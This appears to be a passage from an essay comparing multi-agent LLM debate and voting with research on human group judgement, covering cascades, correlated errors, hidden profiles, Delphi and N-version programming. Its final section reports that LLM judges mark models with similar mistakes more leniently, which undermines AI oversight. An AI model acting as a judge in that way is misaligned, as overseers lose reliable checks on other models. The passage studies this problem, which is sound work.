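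A majority vote can become less reliable even when each agent's accuracy stays the same. In the example, the first five answers are independent, and their majority is right 83.7% of the time. After the agents read one another's answers once, they share whatever belief those answers happened to produce. The errors in their new answers have a correlation of 0.05, and the majority is right 81.3% of the time. If a debate led all five agents to the same answer without changing their average accuracy, the majority would be right only 70% of the time.

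Real debates break several of the model's assumptions. Its agents only count answers, but in the experiments by Choi and colleagues each agent reads its peers' full responses, so a sound argument may persuade more agents than a bad one, or a fluent but mistaken argument may persuade the most. The model treats every answer as new evidence, although a second-round answer partly repeats the first round. Its agents also never return to the question, but the prompts in the experiments repeat it each time. Average accuracy stayed roughly level on most benchmarks, but one language model's accuracy on formal logic fell from 49% to 40% over five rounds.

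The theorem is therefore most useful as a baseline. For debate to improve the average agent, right answers must attract agents more strongly than wrong ones do, and by a wide margin if the agents are already fairly accurate. When 70 of every 100 answers are right, 70 can become wrong and only 30 can be corrected, so wrong agents must switch to the right answer more than 2.3 times as readily as right agents switch to a wrong one.

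### When a good answer can spread

Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, set out conditions under which right answers have such an advantage. In their analysis, an agent's answer depends on a latent concept, which is its underlying interpretation of the task. One reviewer might see the Wasmtime change as routine tidying, and another as a change in what a number refers to. Other agents' responses are evidence about which interpretation is correct. After reading responses *z*₁ to *z*ₙ to a task *x*, an agent's belief in concept θ is proportional to

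Pr(θ) × Pr(*x* | θ) × Pr(*z*₁ | θ) × … × Pr(*z*ₙ | θ)

Hu and colleagues assume that the correct concept fits the task better than any other concept and makes the right answer more likely. They also assume that no agent rules out any concept entirely, that responses are independent once the concept is fixed, and that at least one first-round response fits the correct concept better than it fits any other. From these assumptions they prove that such a response raises expected accuracy in the next round, and that the final result of the debate is more accurate than the initial majority vote.

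The mechanism is plausible, but the proofs have gaps. One good response may not be enough to outweigh misleading ones. If one response is four times as likely under the correct concept as under a wrong one, but two others are each three times as likely under the wrong one, the three together favour the wrong concept by 9 to 4, whereas three uninformative responses would favour neither.

The comparison with voting also leaves out the main benefit of a vote. The proof treats the initial majority's accuracy as at most the average agent's accuracy plus a small correction. For five independent agents who are each right 70% of the time, this correction is almost 14 percentage points. If a debate ends in full agreement, the group is only as accurate as its average member, so discussion would have to raise that member's accuracy from 70% to about 84% to match the blind vote. The debates that Hu and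 colleagues ran tended to end with all seven agents right or all seven wrong.

The independence assumption is also hard to satisfy, because after the first round every response draws on the same earlier ones. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that copying may violate it. An agent that multiplies the probabilities anyway will count the same evidence repeatedly, as the reviewers who averaged did. *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE* (2025) starts from the same latent-concept view but warns that debate can strengthen correct hypotheses when responses are diverse and entrench shared misconceptions when responses are correlated.

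Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*, argue that the two theories are compatible because debate is neutral among symmetrical agents but corrective when an agent gives a sufficiently informative response. They propose that a leading agent should answer alone and consult others only when it is uncertain. Breaking the symmetry removes the guarantee that accuracy stays level, but accuracy could then fall as well as rise. Their proof that selective consultation helps assumes that the leader benefits from a good response and loses nothing, on average, when no good response is available.

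### What discussion cannot add

Even a debate that corrects errors has a limit. Shin applies the data-processing inequality, a standard result in information theory, to agents that receive some evidence *E*, produce first answers *O*⁰, and then repeatedly rewrite one another's answers. If each round depends only on the previous one, then

I(*E*; *O*ᵗ⁺¹) ≤ I(*E*; *O*ᵗ)

Here I is mutual information, which measures how much the answers reveal about the evidence. Rewriting can preserve or lose this information but can't create it, just as a summary of a summary can't restore a fact the first summary left out. If the agents learn about the truth only through the evidence, the same limit applies to what their answers reveal about the truth.

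Shin lists four conditions for the bound: the agents share one set of weights, they see the evidence only at the start, each step depends only on the step before, and the system combines their outputs symmetrically. Many debates do not meet the condition about evidence. In the procedures used by Choi and colleagues and by Hu and colleagues, agents see the task again in every round, so an agent can still notice a detail that everyone first missed. A weaker limit still applies. Without new input, the group's answers cannot contain more information about the truth than the agents' contexts and weights did.

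Voting loses information too. Shin proves that a tally with *K* possible values carries at most log₂*K* bits, however much evidence the votes are based on. Five yes-or-no votes have six possible tallies, so the tally carries at most 2.6 bits, and a report of only the winning side carries at most one bit. A system that counts votes early should therefore keep the reviews as well as the count.

The bound applies to everything the group knows, and reveals little about how well each agent uses it. A reviewer may have both the Wasmtime function and its caller in its context and still overlook the mismatch. A colleague's message to "compare the two numberings" adds no new fact about the code, but it may well lead the reviewer to the mismatch. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) makes the general point that more computation can improve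 access to the information in the inputs without raising the bound. If the reviewer instead runs a test or opens another file, it obtains new input, which raises the bound.

When agents start with different evidence, communication can also give each of them more information without adding to the group's total. This is the best argument for letting them talk.

### Three clues and three wrong votes

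In a simplified version of the Wasmtime case, the change is dangerous only if three conditions all hold. The function must expect a number from the shorter numbering, the caller must supply one from the full numbering, and the program must accept modules with imported tables, since otherwise the two numberings are identical. Each condition holds half the time, independently of the others. Each of three reviewers can check only one condition.

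| Conditions known to hold | Chance that the change is flawed |
|---|---|
| None | 12.5% |
| One | 25% |
| Two | 50% |
| All three | 100% |

Here all three conditions hold. Each reviewer confirms its own condition, calculates a 25% chance of a flaw and votes "safe". The blind vote is unanimous and wrong, although each reviewer reasoned soundly and without copying. Giving each condition to ten reviewers would only produce thirty wrong votes. If the three reviewers share their findings, however, each can conclude with certainty that the change is flawed. Psychologists call tasks of this kind hidden profiles and have run many experiments on them with human groups.

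Whether the group finds the answer depends on what the reviewers exchange. Sharing votes would not help, because each reviewer votes "safe" whether or not its condition holds. Averaging their probabilities would not help either, because the average would also be 25%. But a coordinator that knew about the three conditions could work out the answer from the separate probabilities. A reviewer whose condition failed would report 0%, so three reports of 25% show that all the conditions hold.

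In the queue, the reviewers had interchangeable evidence and shared only their verdicts, so communication suppressed independent votes and added little information. Here they have complementary evidence and share the facts. A designer may not know in advance which situation a question will resemble.

### Vote first, then pool the evidence

The reviewers with the three clues can vote before they talk. They commit to three "safe" verdicts, exchange their findings and vote again. The maintainer then sees a unanimous vote reverse, along with three specific facts to check. Mistakes are harder to repair when reviewers see other votes first, because once a reviewer in the queue has joined a cascade, nobody can recover its private signal from its vote.

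In terms of information, let *X* be the truth, *V* the blind votes and *D* everything the agents write or vote afterwards. Then

I(*X*; *V*, *D*) ≥ I(*X*; *D*)

Someone who has both records can always ignore the blind votes, so keeping them cannot reduce the available information. Bikhchandani and colleagues similarly conclude that, in a queue, it may be better to hide the first *n* choices until later. If nine reviewers vote blind and a tenth then sees all nine votes, the tenth can be right 90% of the time, compared with 75% for a reviewer at the end of a queue.

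Blind commitment need not add much work, because debates usually begin with a round of separate answers anyway, and the system only has to save them. The early voters lose the small gain in accuracy from reading others' answers first, but they can get it back when they revise. These models don't address whether an agent that has committed to a verdict becomes less willing to change it. If it does, the group will lose some of the benefit of pooling evidence.

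If several reviewers change their verdicts after one of them posts the caller's code, the maintainer has better reason to use the later vote than the blind one. But if they change after seeing only a tally, the maintainer has good reason to go back to the blind vote.

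## Evidence from human groups

The models of communication do not show whether people who have committed to a verdict become less willing to change it, but experiments on conformity suggest that they do. In the early 1950s, Solomon Asch asked people to pick the line that matched another in length, after several accomplices had announced the same wrong answer. Participants gave the same wrong answer about a third of the time. Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard repeated the task in 1955 and had some participants write down their own judgement before they heard the others. These participants copied far fewer errors, even when they knew nobody would read what they had written. Becker (2018) notes in *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds* that people in Deutsch and Gerard's study also conformed less when they answered anonymously.

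Asch's accomplices gave wrong answers on every trial used to measure conformity, so anyone who ignored them did well. In most groups the others are sometimes right, and a person who ignores them avoids their mistakes but also misses their corrections. Later experiments therefore measured accuracy, and many found that exchanging views can make a group's members more accurate individually while making their combined answer less accurate.

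### Revising after seeing other people's numbers

Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, tested 144 students in Zurich in groups of 12, with each student in a separate cubicle. The students estimated six facts about Switzerland, such as the number of murders in 2006, and gave five estimates for each. On two questions they saw nobody else's answers, as a control. On two others they saw the group's average between rounds, and on the last two they saw every member's estimates. The experimenters paid students for accuracy but not for agreement. Because the questions had true answers, the experimenters could also measure error. This was impossible in the Music Lab experiment, where people saw how often others had downloaded a song, because no song was the correct choice.

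The true number of murders was 198. The average first estimate was 838, because a few guesses were enormous. Lorenz and colleagues therefore judged each group by the geometric mean of its estimates, which is calculated from the average of their logarithms. The geometric mean of all first estimates was 174. When students saw other answers, their estimates moved much closer together, but the error of the geometric mean barely changed. In the solo control, the spread of the estimates and the error both stayed almost the same.

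The students also became more confident, while the true value moved closer to the edge of their range of estimates. The three risk estimates used earlier, 54, 60 and 72 with a true value of 60, show how the range can shift in this way. Suppose everyone moves halfway to the group's average of 62 in each round. After three rounds the estimates are 61, 61.75 and 63.25. The average individual squared error has dropped from 60 to about 5 and the group's squared error is still 4. The true value now lies outside the range, but someone who saw only the last round would think the group had estimated it precisely.

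The study's title led to a dispute about what influence had undermined. Farrell (2011), in *Social influence benefits the wisdom of individuals in the crowd*, reanalysed the data and noted that individual estimates had improved. Rauhut (2011), in *Reply to Farrell*, agreed and added that, by the earlier formula for averages, individual error must fall by the same amount as diversity if the group's error stays the same. Rauhut was concerned about an outside decision-maker who sees confident experts with differing opinions and assumes that the truth lies between them, when influence may have shifted their opinions so that it lies at the edge of their range.

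Neither side showed that the group's estimate had become less accurate. Lorenz and colleagues report a slight improvement, mostly when students saw the average, but suspect this was an accident of the questions. The geometric mean was usually too low and the displayed average too high, so seeing the average pulled estimates in the right direction. *Impact of sharing full versus averaged social information* (Jayles, Sire and Kurvers, 2021) later compared full and averaged displays and found similar gains in accuracy. Becker argues that the Zurich experiment was too small to detect an improvement.

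### Who moves and who stays put

Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola published a larger experiment in 2017, which Becker's dissertation describes in detail. They recruited 1,360 people online to estimate quantities from pictures, such as the number of sweets in a jar or the calories in a meal. Each person answered three times. In 13 networks of 40 people, everyone had the same number of neighbours and saw the average of those neighbours' estimates between rounds. Another 13 networks had one central member with far more connections than anyone else. Eight control groups of 40 did not see anyone else's estimates.

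In the networks without a centre, the spread of estimates fell by 43% and the average individual error by 23%. The error of the group's mean fell by 10% and that of its median by 12%. In the control groups, individual error fell by only 3% and neither the mean nor the median became reliably more accurate, so thinking again can't explain the improvement.

The group's mean improved because people who started further from the truth revised more. Simple averaging would have left it unchanged. Suppose the true value is 60 and two people estimate 60 and 90, for an average of 75. If each gives 60% of the weight to their own estimate, they move to 72 and 78, and the average is still 75. But if the accurate person gives 80% of the weight to their own estimate and the other gives only 40%, they move to 66 and 72, and the average drops to 69. Across the experiment, the correlation between error and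 size of revision was 0.41. Part of that correlation arises because people far from the truth also tend to be far from their neighbours, but a correlation of 0.25 remained after Becker and Brackbill allowed for this.

The central member largely determined what happened in the other networks. The error of the group's mean fell by 43% when that person's first estimate lay in the direction of the truth, and rose by 19% when it lay in the other direction. The gap between the central member's estimate and the group's first average correlated at 0.92 with the group's later movement, as DeGroot's model predicts. A system in which one coordinating agent summarises its own view for all the others has the same structure as these networks.

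A network without a centre is not always better, however. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants. Exchange was more likely to improve a group's average when the first estimates included a few wildly large guesses, as in Zurich. Those guesses dominate a plain average, whereas a person who happens to have more influence than others is unlikely to have made one of them. When the first estimates were closer to a bell curve, unequal influence did harm. Similarly, in a simulation in *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012), whether influence helped depended on the accuracy and diversity of the first estimates. A designer can limit the effect of wild guesses without any communication by taking the median of blind estimates instead of the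 average.

### Talking in small groups

The people in these experiments exchanged only numbers. *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* (Navajas, Niella and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment in which people could talk. At an event in Buenos Aires, a speaker asked 5,180 audience members eight general-knowledge questions, including the height of the Eiffel Tower, and gave them 20 seconds to answer each one alone. The audience then split into groups of five, which discussed four of the questions and had a minute to agree on an answer to each. Finally, everyone answered all eight questions again, alone.

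Most groups had at least one incomplete answer sheet, which left 280 groups for the main analysis. The average of four group answers, from 20 people, had 49% less error than the average of all 1,400 first estimates. For the four questions that the groups had not discussed, second estimates reduced the error of the crowd's average by less than 3%, so the benefit came from talking. Navajas and colleagues tried to reproduce the group answers with seven simple rules, such as taking the median or following the most confident member, but the groups' actual answers were more accurate than those any rule produced. In a later laboratory run with 100 students, participants mostly reported that they had shared arguments and reasoned together.

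Discussion made the answers within each group more alike but increased the differences between groups. Since the groups did not hear one another, their remaining errors could still cancel out. Averaging revised answers from people in different groups gave 26% less error than averaging the same number from a single group. The average of five revised answers, each from a different group, was more accurate than the average of all the first estimates in the hall.

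They also found that a single group's answer was no more accurate than the average of its five members' first estimates, which matters more for a project with only five reviewers. Two groups were no better than ten people answering alone, and the advantage appeared only with three or more groups. A designer with fifteen agents might do better with three separate discussions than with one large one, though the people in these groups were answering numerical questions that they knew a little about and could roughly estimate by reasoning.

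### Answering in turn

In all the experiments on estimates, everyone answered alone before seeing anyone else's answer. Frey and van de Rijt (2020) removed that step in *Social Influence Undermines the Wisdom of the Crowd in Sequential Decision Making*. People in groups of 10 to 14 answered one after another. Each of the 30 questions had two options, such as which of two shapes was larger or which painting was by Van Gogh. In one condition, each person saw how often earlier participants had chosen each option. In the other, they saw no information about earlier choices.

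Individuals answered more accurately when they could see the earlier votes, but their majorities were more often wrong. On the 25 questions that most people got right alone, Frey and van de Rijt counted 160 correct majorities out of 200 with visible votes and 179 out of 200 without. In seven of the eight sessions, the people who could not see earlier votes produced more correct majorities, and the eighth was a tie. The cascade model predicts this pattern, although real participants followed earlier votes less strictly than the model's reasoners do.

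In an online version with groups of 100, cascades on easy questions often broke as later participants corrected early mistakes. On difficult questions, a mistaken early majority survived all 100 votes, according to the European University Institute's summary, *When the wisdom of the crowd turns negative* (2020).

Visible votes could help on questions that most people got wrong alone. In the groups of 100, the majority was right on such questions only 9% of the time when votes were blind, compared with 30% when they were visible. A large blind vote on a misleading question almost always fails, whereas people voting in turn can succeed if the first few happen to be right. The online groups of 15 showed no such difference. Visible majorities were still usually wrong, so this is a poor reason to let agents vote in turn, but it is a reason for caution about relying on a larger blind vote.

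### What groups leave unsaid

Seeing how people vote is a poor substitute for learning what they know. In 1985, Garold Stasser and William Titus tested whether people share what they know when they talk. They asked groups of four students to choose the best of three candidates for student president. On the full evidence, the best candidate had eight favourable traits and the other two had four each. When every student read all the information about the candidates, 83% of the groups chose the best one.

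In other groups, the experimenters divided the same evidence among the members. Each student read only two of the best candidate's eight good traits, along with all the bad ones. About a quarter of these students preferred the best candidate before the discussion, and only 18% of the groups chose that candidate afterwards. Any group could have found the right answer by pooling its members' notes. This division of evidence is called a hidden profile, and the three clues about the Wasmtime change are another example.

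Part of the reason is arithmetic. Stasser and Titus modelled discussion as a process in which each member who knows a fact mentions it with some probability *p*. If *n* members know it, the chance that it comes up is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If each member mentions a fact they know with probability *p* = 0.3, a fact that all four members know comes up 76% of the time, and a fact that only one member knows comes up 30% of the time. The group spends most of its time on what everyone already knew. If the answer requires three facts, each known to a different person, the chance that all three come up is under 3%.

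Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod combined the results of 65 hidden-profile studies in 2012. Groups whose evidence was divided among their members were eight times less likely to find the best option than groups in which every member had all the evidence.

Mentioning a fact does not always change people's minds. In 2003, Tobias Greitemeyer and Stefan Schulz-Hardt had individuals form a preference from part of the evidence, then gave them all of it. Many kept their first preference because they judged the facts that supported it to be more important and more credible. In 2010, Andreas Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt found that people who learned one another's preferences at the start paid less attention to the evidence that followed and made worse decisions.

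A blind vote can't solve a hidden profile, and free discussion often fails too, so a designer who divides the evidence has to make each agent report what only it has seen. The finding about preferences also suggests that agents can record their verdicts blind, but the system should keep them sealed until every agent has shared its evidence. If the system reveals the tally first, agents may start the discussion from the majority's view and still hold it at the end.

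Commitment also has a drawback. Writing down an answer protected Deutsch and Gerard's participants from accomplices who were wrong, but Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt's participants held on to preferences that the evidence no longer supported. Blind commitment should therefore keep a permanent record of an agent's verdict without discouraging the agent from giving a different one later.

### Forecasters and peer reviewers

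In *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds*, Da and Huang (2015) studied forecasting outside the laboratory on Estimize, a website that collects forecasts of company earnings. They tracked which forecasts users looked at before entering their own. The more forecasts a user had viewed, the less weight they gave to their own information. Individual forecasts became more accurate, but the consensus became less accurate because less of users' private information reached it.

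Reading earlier posts can make individual estimates more accurate but the group's average less accurate, as in the example of the three reviewers who averaged what they read. If each private estimate has a variance of 1, the second reviewer's posted estimate has a variance of 0.5 and the third's has a variance of 0.39. The average of the three posted estimates has a variance of 0.51, compared with 0.33 for the average of three blind estimates.

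Users who choose to look at more may also differ in other ways, so Da and Huang worked with Estimize on experiments that restricted what users could see. According to the Mendoza School of Business at the University of Notre Dame, the data covered 2,516 users and 2,147 earnings announcements. The Estimize consensus was more accurate than Wall Street's 64% of the time when users could not see other forecasts, compared with 57% when they could. Estimize made forecasting blind in 2015. The school says accuracy has risen greatly since then, but other changes over that period may have contributed.

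Estimize could make this change easily because it sells the consensus. A user who wants the best personal forecast has good reason to look at other users' forecasts first. The same conflict between individual and group accuracy arises among AI agents if a developer scores each agent on its own forecasts.

A trial in peer review gave a different result. *A Large Scale Randomized Controlled Trial on Herding in Peer-Review Discussions* (Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues, 2020) tested whether the person who opens a discussion sways its outcome. The trial covered 1,544 papers submitted to ICML 2020, a large machine learning conference. Reviewers wrote their reviews separately before discussing each paper. For 755 randomly chosen papers, the organisers asked the most positive reviewer to open the discussion and later asked the most negative one to contribute. They reversed the order for the other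 789. Asking both reviewers in each case kept the participants similar, so that only the order differed.

Reviewers did not always comply with the requests, but the two groups still had different openers. On a scale from 1 to 6, the person who opened the discussion had given an average score of 4.03 in the first group and 2.76 in the second. If openers had swayed the other reviewers, the first group should have had a higher acceptance rate. Its rate was slightly lower, 21% against 25%, a difference that chance could explain. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 8 percentage points lower to 1 point higher, so any herding toward the opener was probably small.

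Reviewers did influence one another. The spread of scores on a paper fell by about a fifth during the discussion, and the reviewers who opened the discussion moved their scores toward the average. But the average score hardly changed in either group, and the order of speaking had no detectable effect on it.

Earlier laboratory studies, which Stelmakh and colleagues summarise, had found that the first proposal in a meeting predicts the group's decision better than its members' initial opinions do. In most of those studies, the first speaker had volunteered. Assertive people may both speak first and persuade others, so the order itself may not matter. Unlike the participants in those studies, every ICML reviewer had already submitted a score and a written argument, which Stelmakh and colleagues suggest may have anchored them. In that case, blind commitment would have limited the first speaker's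 influence, but the trial can't establish this because it had no comparison group that skipped the initial reviews.

The trial also did not measure whether discussion led to better decisions, since nobody knows which papers deserved acceptance. Stelmakh and colleagues cite a 2000 experiment by Hofer and colleagues in which pairs of doctors reviewed the quality of medical care and then discussed their ratings. Discussion increased agreement within each pair but not between different pairs. If it had brought the doctors closer to a correct rating, the pairs should have moved closer to each other too. Developers can run the same check on AI agents without knowing the right answers, by having several separate groups discuss the same question and seeing whether the groups' answers move closer together.

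### The Delphi method and its successors

In the early 1950s, researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American institute that advised the Air Force, developed a procedure called Delphi, in which experts commit to their answers before they exchange views. Each expert answers a questionnaire privately. A coordinator then sends everyone a summary of the answers, usually the median and the range that contains the middle half of the estimates. Experts whose answers fall outside this range may have to give reasons, which the coordinator passes on without names. Everyone then answers again, and after a few rounds the coordinator takes the median of the final answers.

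Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer described an early use of the Delphi method in 1963. Seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs a Soviet planner would need to reduce American arms production by a given amount. Their first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000. After five questionnaires, the highest was only about twice the lowest. Nobody could check whether the later answers were more accurate, and the students in Zurich converged without becoming more accurate as a group.

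In 1999, Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed studies that compared Delphi with other methods on questions with known answers. Delphi was more accurate than ordinary discussion in five studies, less accurate in one and tied in two. It was more accurate than a plain combination of separate individual answers in twelve comparisons, less accurate in two and tied in two. They found no consistent advantage over other structured procedures.

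One such procedure keeps the private first answer but lets people talk face to face before they answer again. In 1973 David Gustafson and colleagues compared four arrangements on probability problems. People answered alone; talked, then answered; exchanged written answers, then revised them; or answered, talked and answered again. The last arrangement, often called estimate-talk-estimate, produced the most accurate answers, and the written exchange produced the least accurate. Becker objects that the people who worked alone answered only once. The study therefore lacks the solo control that Lorenz and Navajas and their colleagues later included, and some of the gain may have come from a second try.

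Andre Delbecq and Andrew Van de Ven developed the nominal group technique, a similar procedure for meetings. Members write down ideas in silence, read them out in turn, discuss them to clear up misunderstandings, and then vote privately. Taking turns also gives each member a chance to mention what only they know.

Whether open discussion or exchanging numerical estimates works better may depend on the question. Almaatouq and colleagues point out that talkative or persuasive people gain influence in open discussion, whereas Delphi keeps influence more equal. In their analysis, unequal influence helps with some distributions of first estimates and hurts with others, which could explain why each method sometimes works better.

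Anonymity does not remove influence, either. *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly* tested a Delphi variant in the laboratory and found that participants influenced one another substantially, even on purely logical questions. The groups did worst on questions that people tend to answer confidently but wrongly. Participants who had said they were undecided did most of the learning. An AI system that forces every agent to choose between "flawed" and "safe" doesn't record which agents were undecided, and those agents may gain the most from discussion.

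### Twenty-seven programs written apart

Delphi and similar methods assume that people who work separately will at least begin with different errors. N-version programming, a software engineering method that Algirdas Avizienis and Liming Chen proposed in 1977, relies more heavily on this assumption. Separate teams write programs from the same specification, and a computer runs them all and takes a majority vote. If the programs fail independently, the vote will almost never fail.

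John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this in 1986. They gave 27 students at two universities the same specification for a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students worked separately, and each program had to pass 200 tests before Knight and Leveson accepted it. They then ran all 27 programs on a million more inputs.

Six of the programs never failed, and the average program failed on about 700 of the million inputs. If failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed on the same input about 127 times. This happened 1,255 times, and on two inputs eight programs failed.

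Voting still helped. A majority of three randomly chosen programs failed on about 37 inputs in a million, a nineteenth of the average program's failure rate. But if the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, a majority would have failed on only about one input in a million, so certifying the system on the assumption of independence would have understated its failure rate by a factor of more than thirty.

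The error correlation was about 0.02, which is equivalent under the formula to 2.9 effective votes out of three. A correlation this small would hardly affect a vote among five reviewers who are each wrong on a fifth of changes. It matters here because programs that rarely fail would almost never fail together if they were independent, so a few shared failures cause nearly all of the vote's failures. As agents become more reliable, an n_eff close to the group size is therefore less of a guarantee that shared failures won't matter.

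Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had explained in 1985 why separation might not be enough. Let θ(*x*) be the chance that a randomly chosen programmer's program fails on input *x*. Two programmers who work apart both fail on that input with probability θ(*x*)². Over all inputs, the chance that both fail is

E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The first term is the rate of joint failure that independence predicts. The second is zero only if every input is equally difficult. Suppose that 99% of inputs cause no failures and that each program fails on a tenth of the rest. Each program then fails on one input in a thousand. Independence predicts that two programs will fail together on one input in a million, but they fail together on one in ten thousand.

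In 1990 Susan Brilliant, Knight and Leveson published an analysis of the faults in the 27 programs. Some programmers had made equivalent mistakes in the same difficult part of the problem. Others had made different mistakes in different parts of their programs, but these still caused failures on the same inputs, which were unusual whether or not the programmers worked separately.

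## Shared errors among models that never communicate

The 27 programs that Knight and Leveson tested had an error correlation of about 0.02. Panels of different language models usually show correlations between 0.25 and 0.5, even when no model sees another's answer. Separate contexts can't lower these correlations, because researchers measured them in models that already had separate contexts.

### Nine judges from seven families

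Kohli tested nine models as judges on natural language inference, in which a judge reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). The models came from seven families and included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each labelled 1,000 items from each of three datasets, with the same prompt and without seeing the others' labels. The datasets contain labels from 100 people for every item, and Kohli treated the most common human label as correct.

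On the main dataset, MNLI, the judges were right 67.5% of the time on average, and their majority was right 72.0% of the time. The correlation of 0.39 in the earlier n_eff example is the mean over all pairs of judges on this dataset. Individual pairs ranged from 0.16 to 0.60, and the exact n_eff was 2.18. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, whereas nine independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. The judges were unanimous on 319 items, and wrong on 29 of those.

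To estimate how accurate an independent panel would be, Kohli built a null model, a simulation that keeps each judge's habits but removes any link between judges. Kohli sorted the items into three groups by how much people disagreed about them, and recorded how often each judge gave each label in each group when the correct label was entailment, neutral or contradiction. The simulation drew each judge's vote at random from these frequencies, 10,000 times per item, and took the majority. The simulated panel was right about 94% of the time. This is higher than the 87% that nine independent judges with the same individual accuracy would reach with only two labels, because with three labels the wrong votes often split.

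The real panel's accuracy was 22 percentage points lower than the simulated panel's. Differences in difficulty between the three groups explained only 7% of this gap, and using ten groups raised the figure to 13.5%. But the groups reflect what people find difficult. If people find an item easy and most models misread it, the null model counts the models' shared error as dependence. The gap therefore measures how much accuracy the panel loses to shared errors, but does not show whether those errors come from hard items or from similarities between the models.

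Kohli repeated the test on a second set of sentence pairs (SNLI), on a task of choosing the more plausible of two hypotheses (AlphaNLI), and on RewardBench, where the judge picks the better of two responses.

| Task | Panel majority | Best single judge | Predicted for independent judges | n_eff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% | 2.18 |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% | 2.35 |
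| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% | 2.48 |
| RewardBench | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% | 1.99 |

The best judge beat the panel on three of the four tasks. This comparison favours the single judge, because Kohli picked that judge after checking the answers. A developer who doesn't know which judge is best still gains from the panel, which beat the average judge on MNLI by 4.5 points. In *SynthAVE*, the panel outperformed its best member.

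On MNLI, at least one judge gave the right label on 949 of the 1,000 items, but better aggregation methods could rarely identify that label. Weighting judges by accuracy raised the panel's accuracy from 72.0% to 72.2%. The judges are so similar in accuracy that even the log-odds rule would give the best one only about 1.6 times the weight of the worst, which seldom overturns a majority. Another standard method, Dawid–Skene, estimates each judge's reliability from its agreement with the others. This makes judges that share the same mistakes look reliable, and accuracy on MNLI fell to 70.7%. Dawid–Skene did better on AlphaNLI, where it closed 10.5% of the gap, the best result for either method on any task. Kohli concludes that no weighting scheme can make up for the missing independent votes. This may be too pessimistic, since weights based on the correlations closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench,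 although they made the panel less accurate on AlphaNLI.

### Ambiguous items and human disagreement

Some of the shared errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?* (2020), which introduced the 100-person labels, took only those MNLI and SNLI items on which exactly three of the five original annotators had agreed. Of the 51 items that all nine judges got wrong, 36 were in the third of items with the most human disagreement. On 22 of them, no label had the support of half the people.

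Suppose one sentence says that a woman is playing a guitar on stage and another says that a woman is asleep in bed. They contradict each other if they describe the same woman at the same moment, but not if they describe two women. *On Reference (In-)Determinacy in Natural Language Inference* (2025) attributes part of the human disagreement between "neutral" and "contradiction" to this ambiguity. Kohli's judges overused "contradiction", which accounted for 26 of the 51 failures. In 14 of those, people had preferred "neutral", so the judges may have shared a defensible reading. In the other 12, people had chosen "entailment", which is harder to explain this way.

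Ambiguity can't fully explain the shared errors. On the 179 MNLI items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.67 independent votes (n_eff). The AlphaNLI items came from a complete dataset not filtered for disagreement, and RewardBench has fixed answers, yet n_eff was about as low on both.

Kohli also estimated that ten people would be worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, depending on the dataset, which corresponds to an error correlation of 0.08 to 0.16, compared with 0.33 to 0.39 for the models. Kohli simulated the ten people by drawing labels at random from the 100 for each item. More importantly, the human majority defines the correct label, so a mistake that most people make doesn't count as an error. The comparison therefore probably exaggerates how independent people are.

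### When two models choose the same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions that both get wrong. Counting only these questions prevents accurate models from looking similar merely because they are usually right. Across 349 models on a public HuggingFace leaderboard, pairs chose the same wrong option 42% of the time, compared with the 13% expected if they had picked wrong options at random. Across 71 models on Helm, a Stanford leaderboard, the figures were 60% and 33%.

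On the HuggingFace data, the rate was 6.6 percentage points higher for two models from the same company and 7.6 points higher for two with the same base architecture, after allowing for other characteristics. On Helm, sharing a company added only 2.2 points, and accuracy mattered more. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average had a rate 13.5 points higher than two models of average accuracy.

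Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure they call CAPA:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement)/(1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the chance that two models pick the same option if each picks at random according to the probabilities it assigns. Expected agreement is the same chance for two unrelated models that are as accurate as these two. If each model gives the right option a probability of 70% on average, and there are four options, expected agreement is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3/3 = 52%. If observed agreement is 76%, CAPA is (0.76 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52) = 0.5.

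Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with models from other developers in the same band. The models' mistakes were more alike in the more accurate bands.

Similarity also affects how models judge one another. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark written answers from 39 models without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One Qwen judge accepted 71% of the answers from a smaller Qwen model but only 67% of those from a more accurate Llama model. This supports the earlier warning about letting one model family both write and review code.

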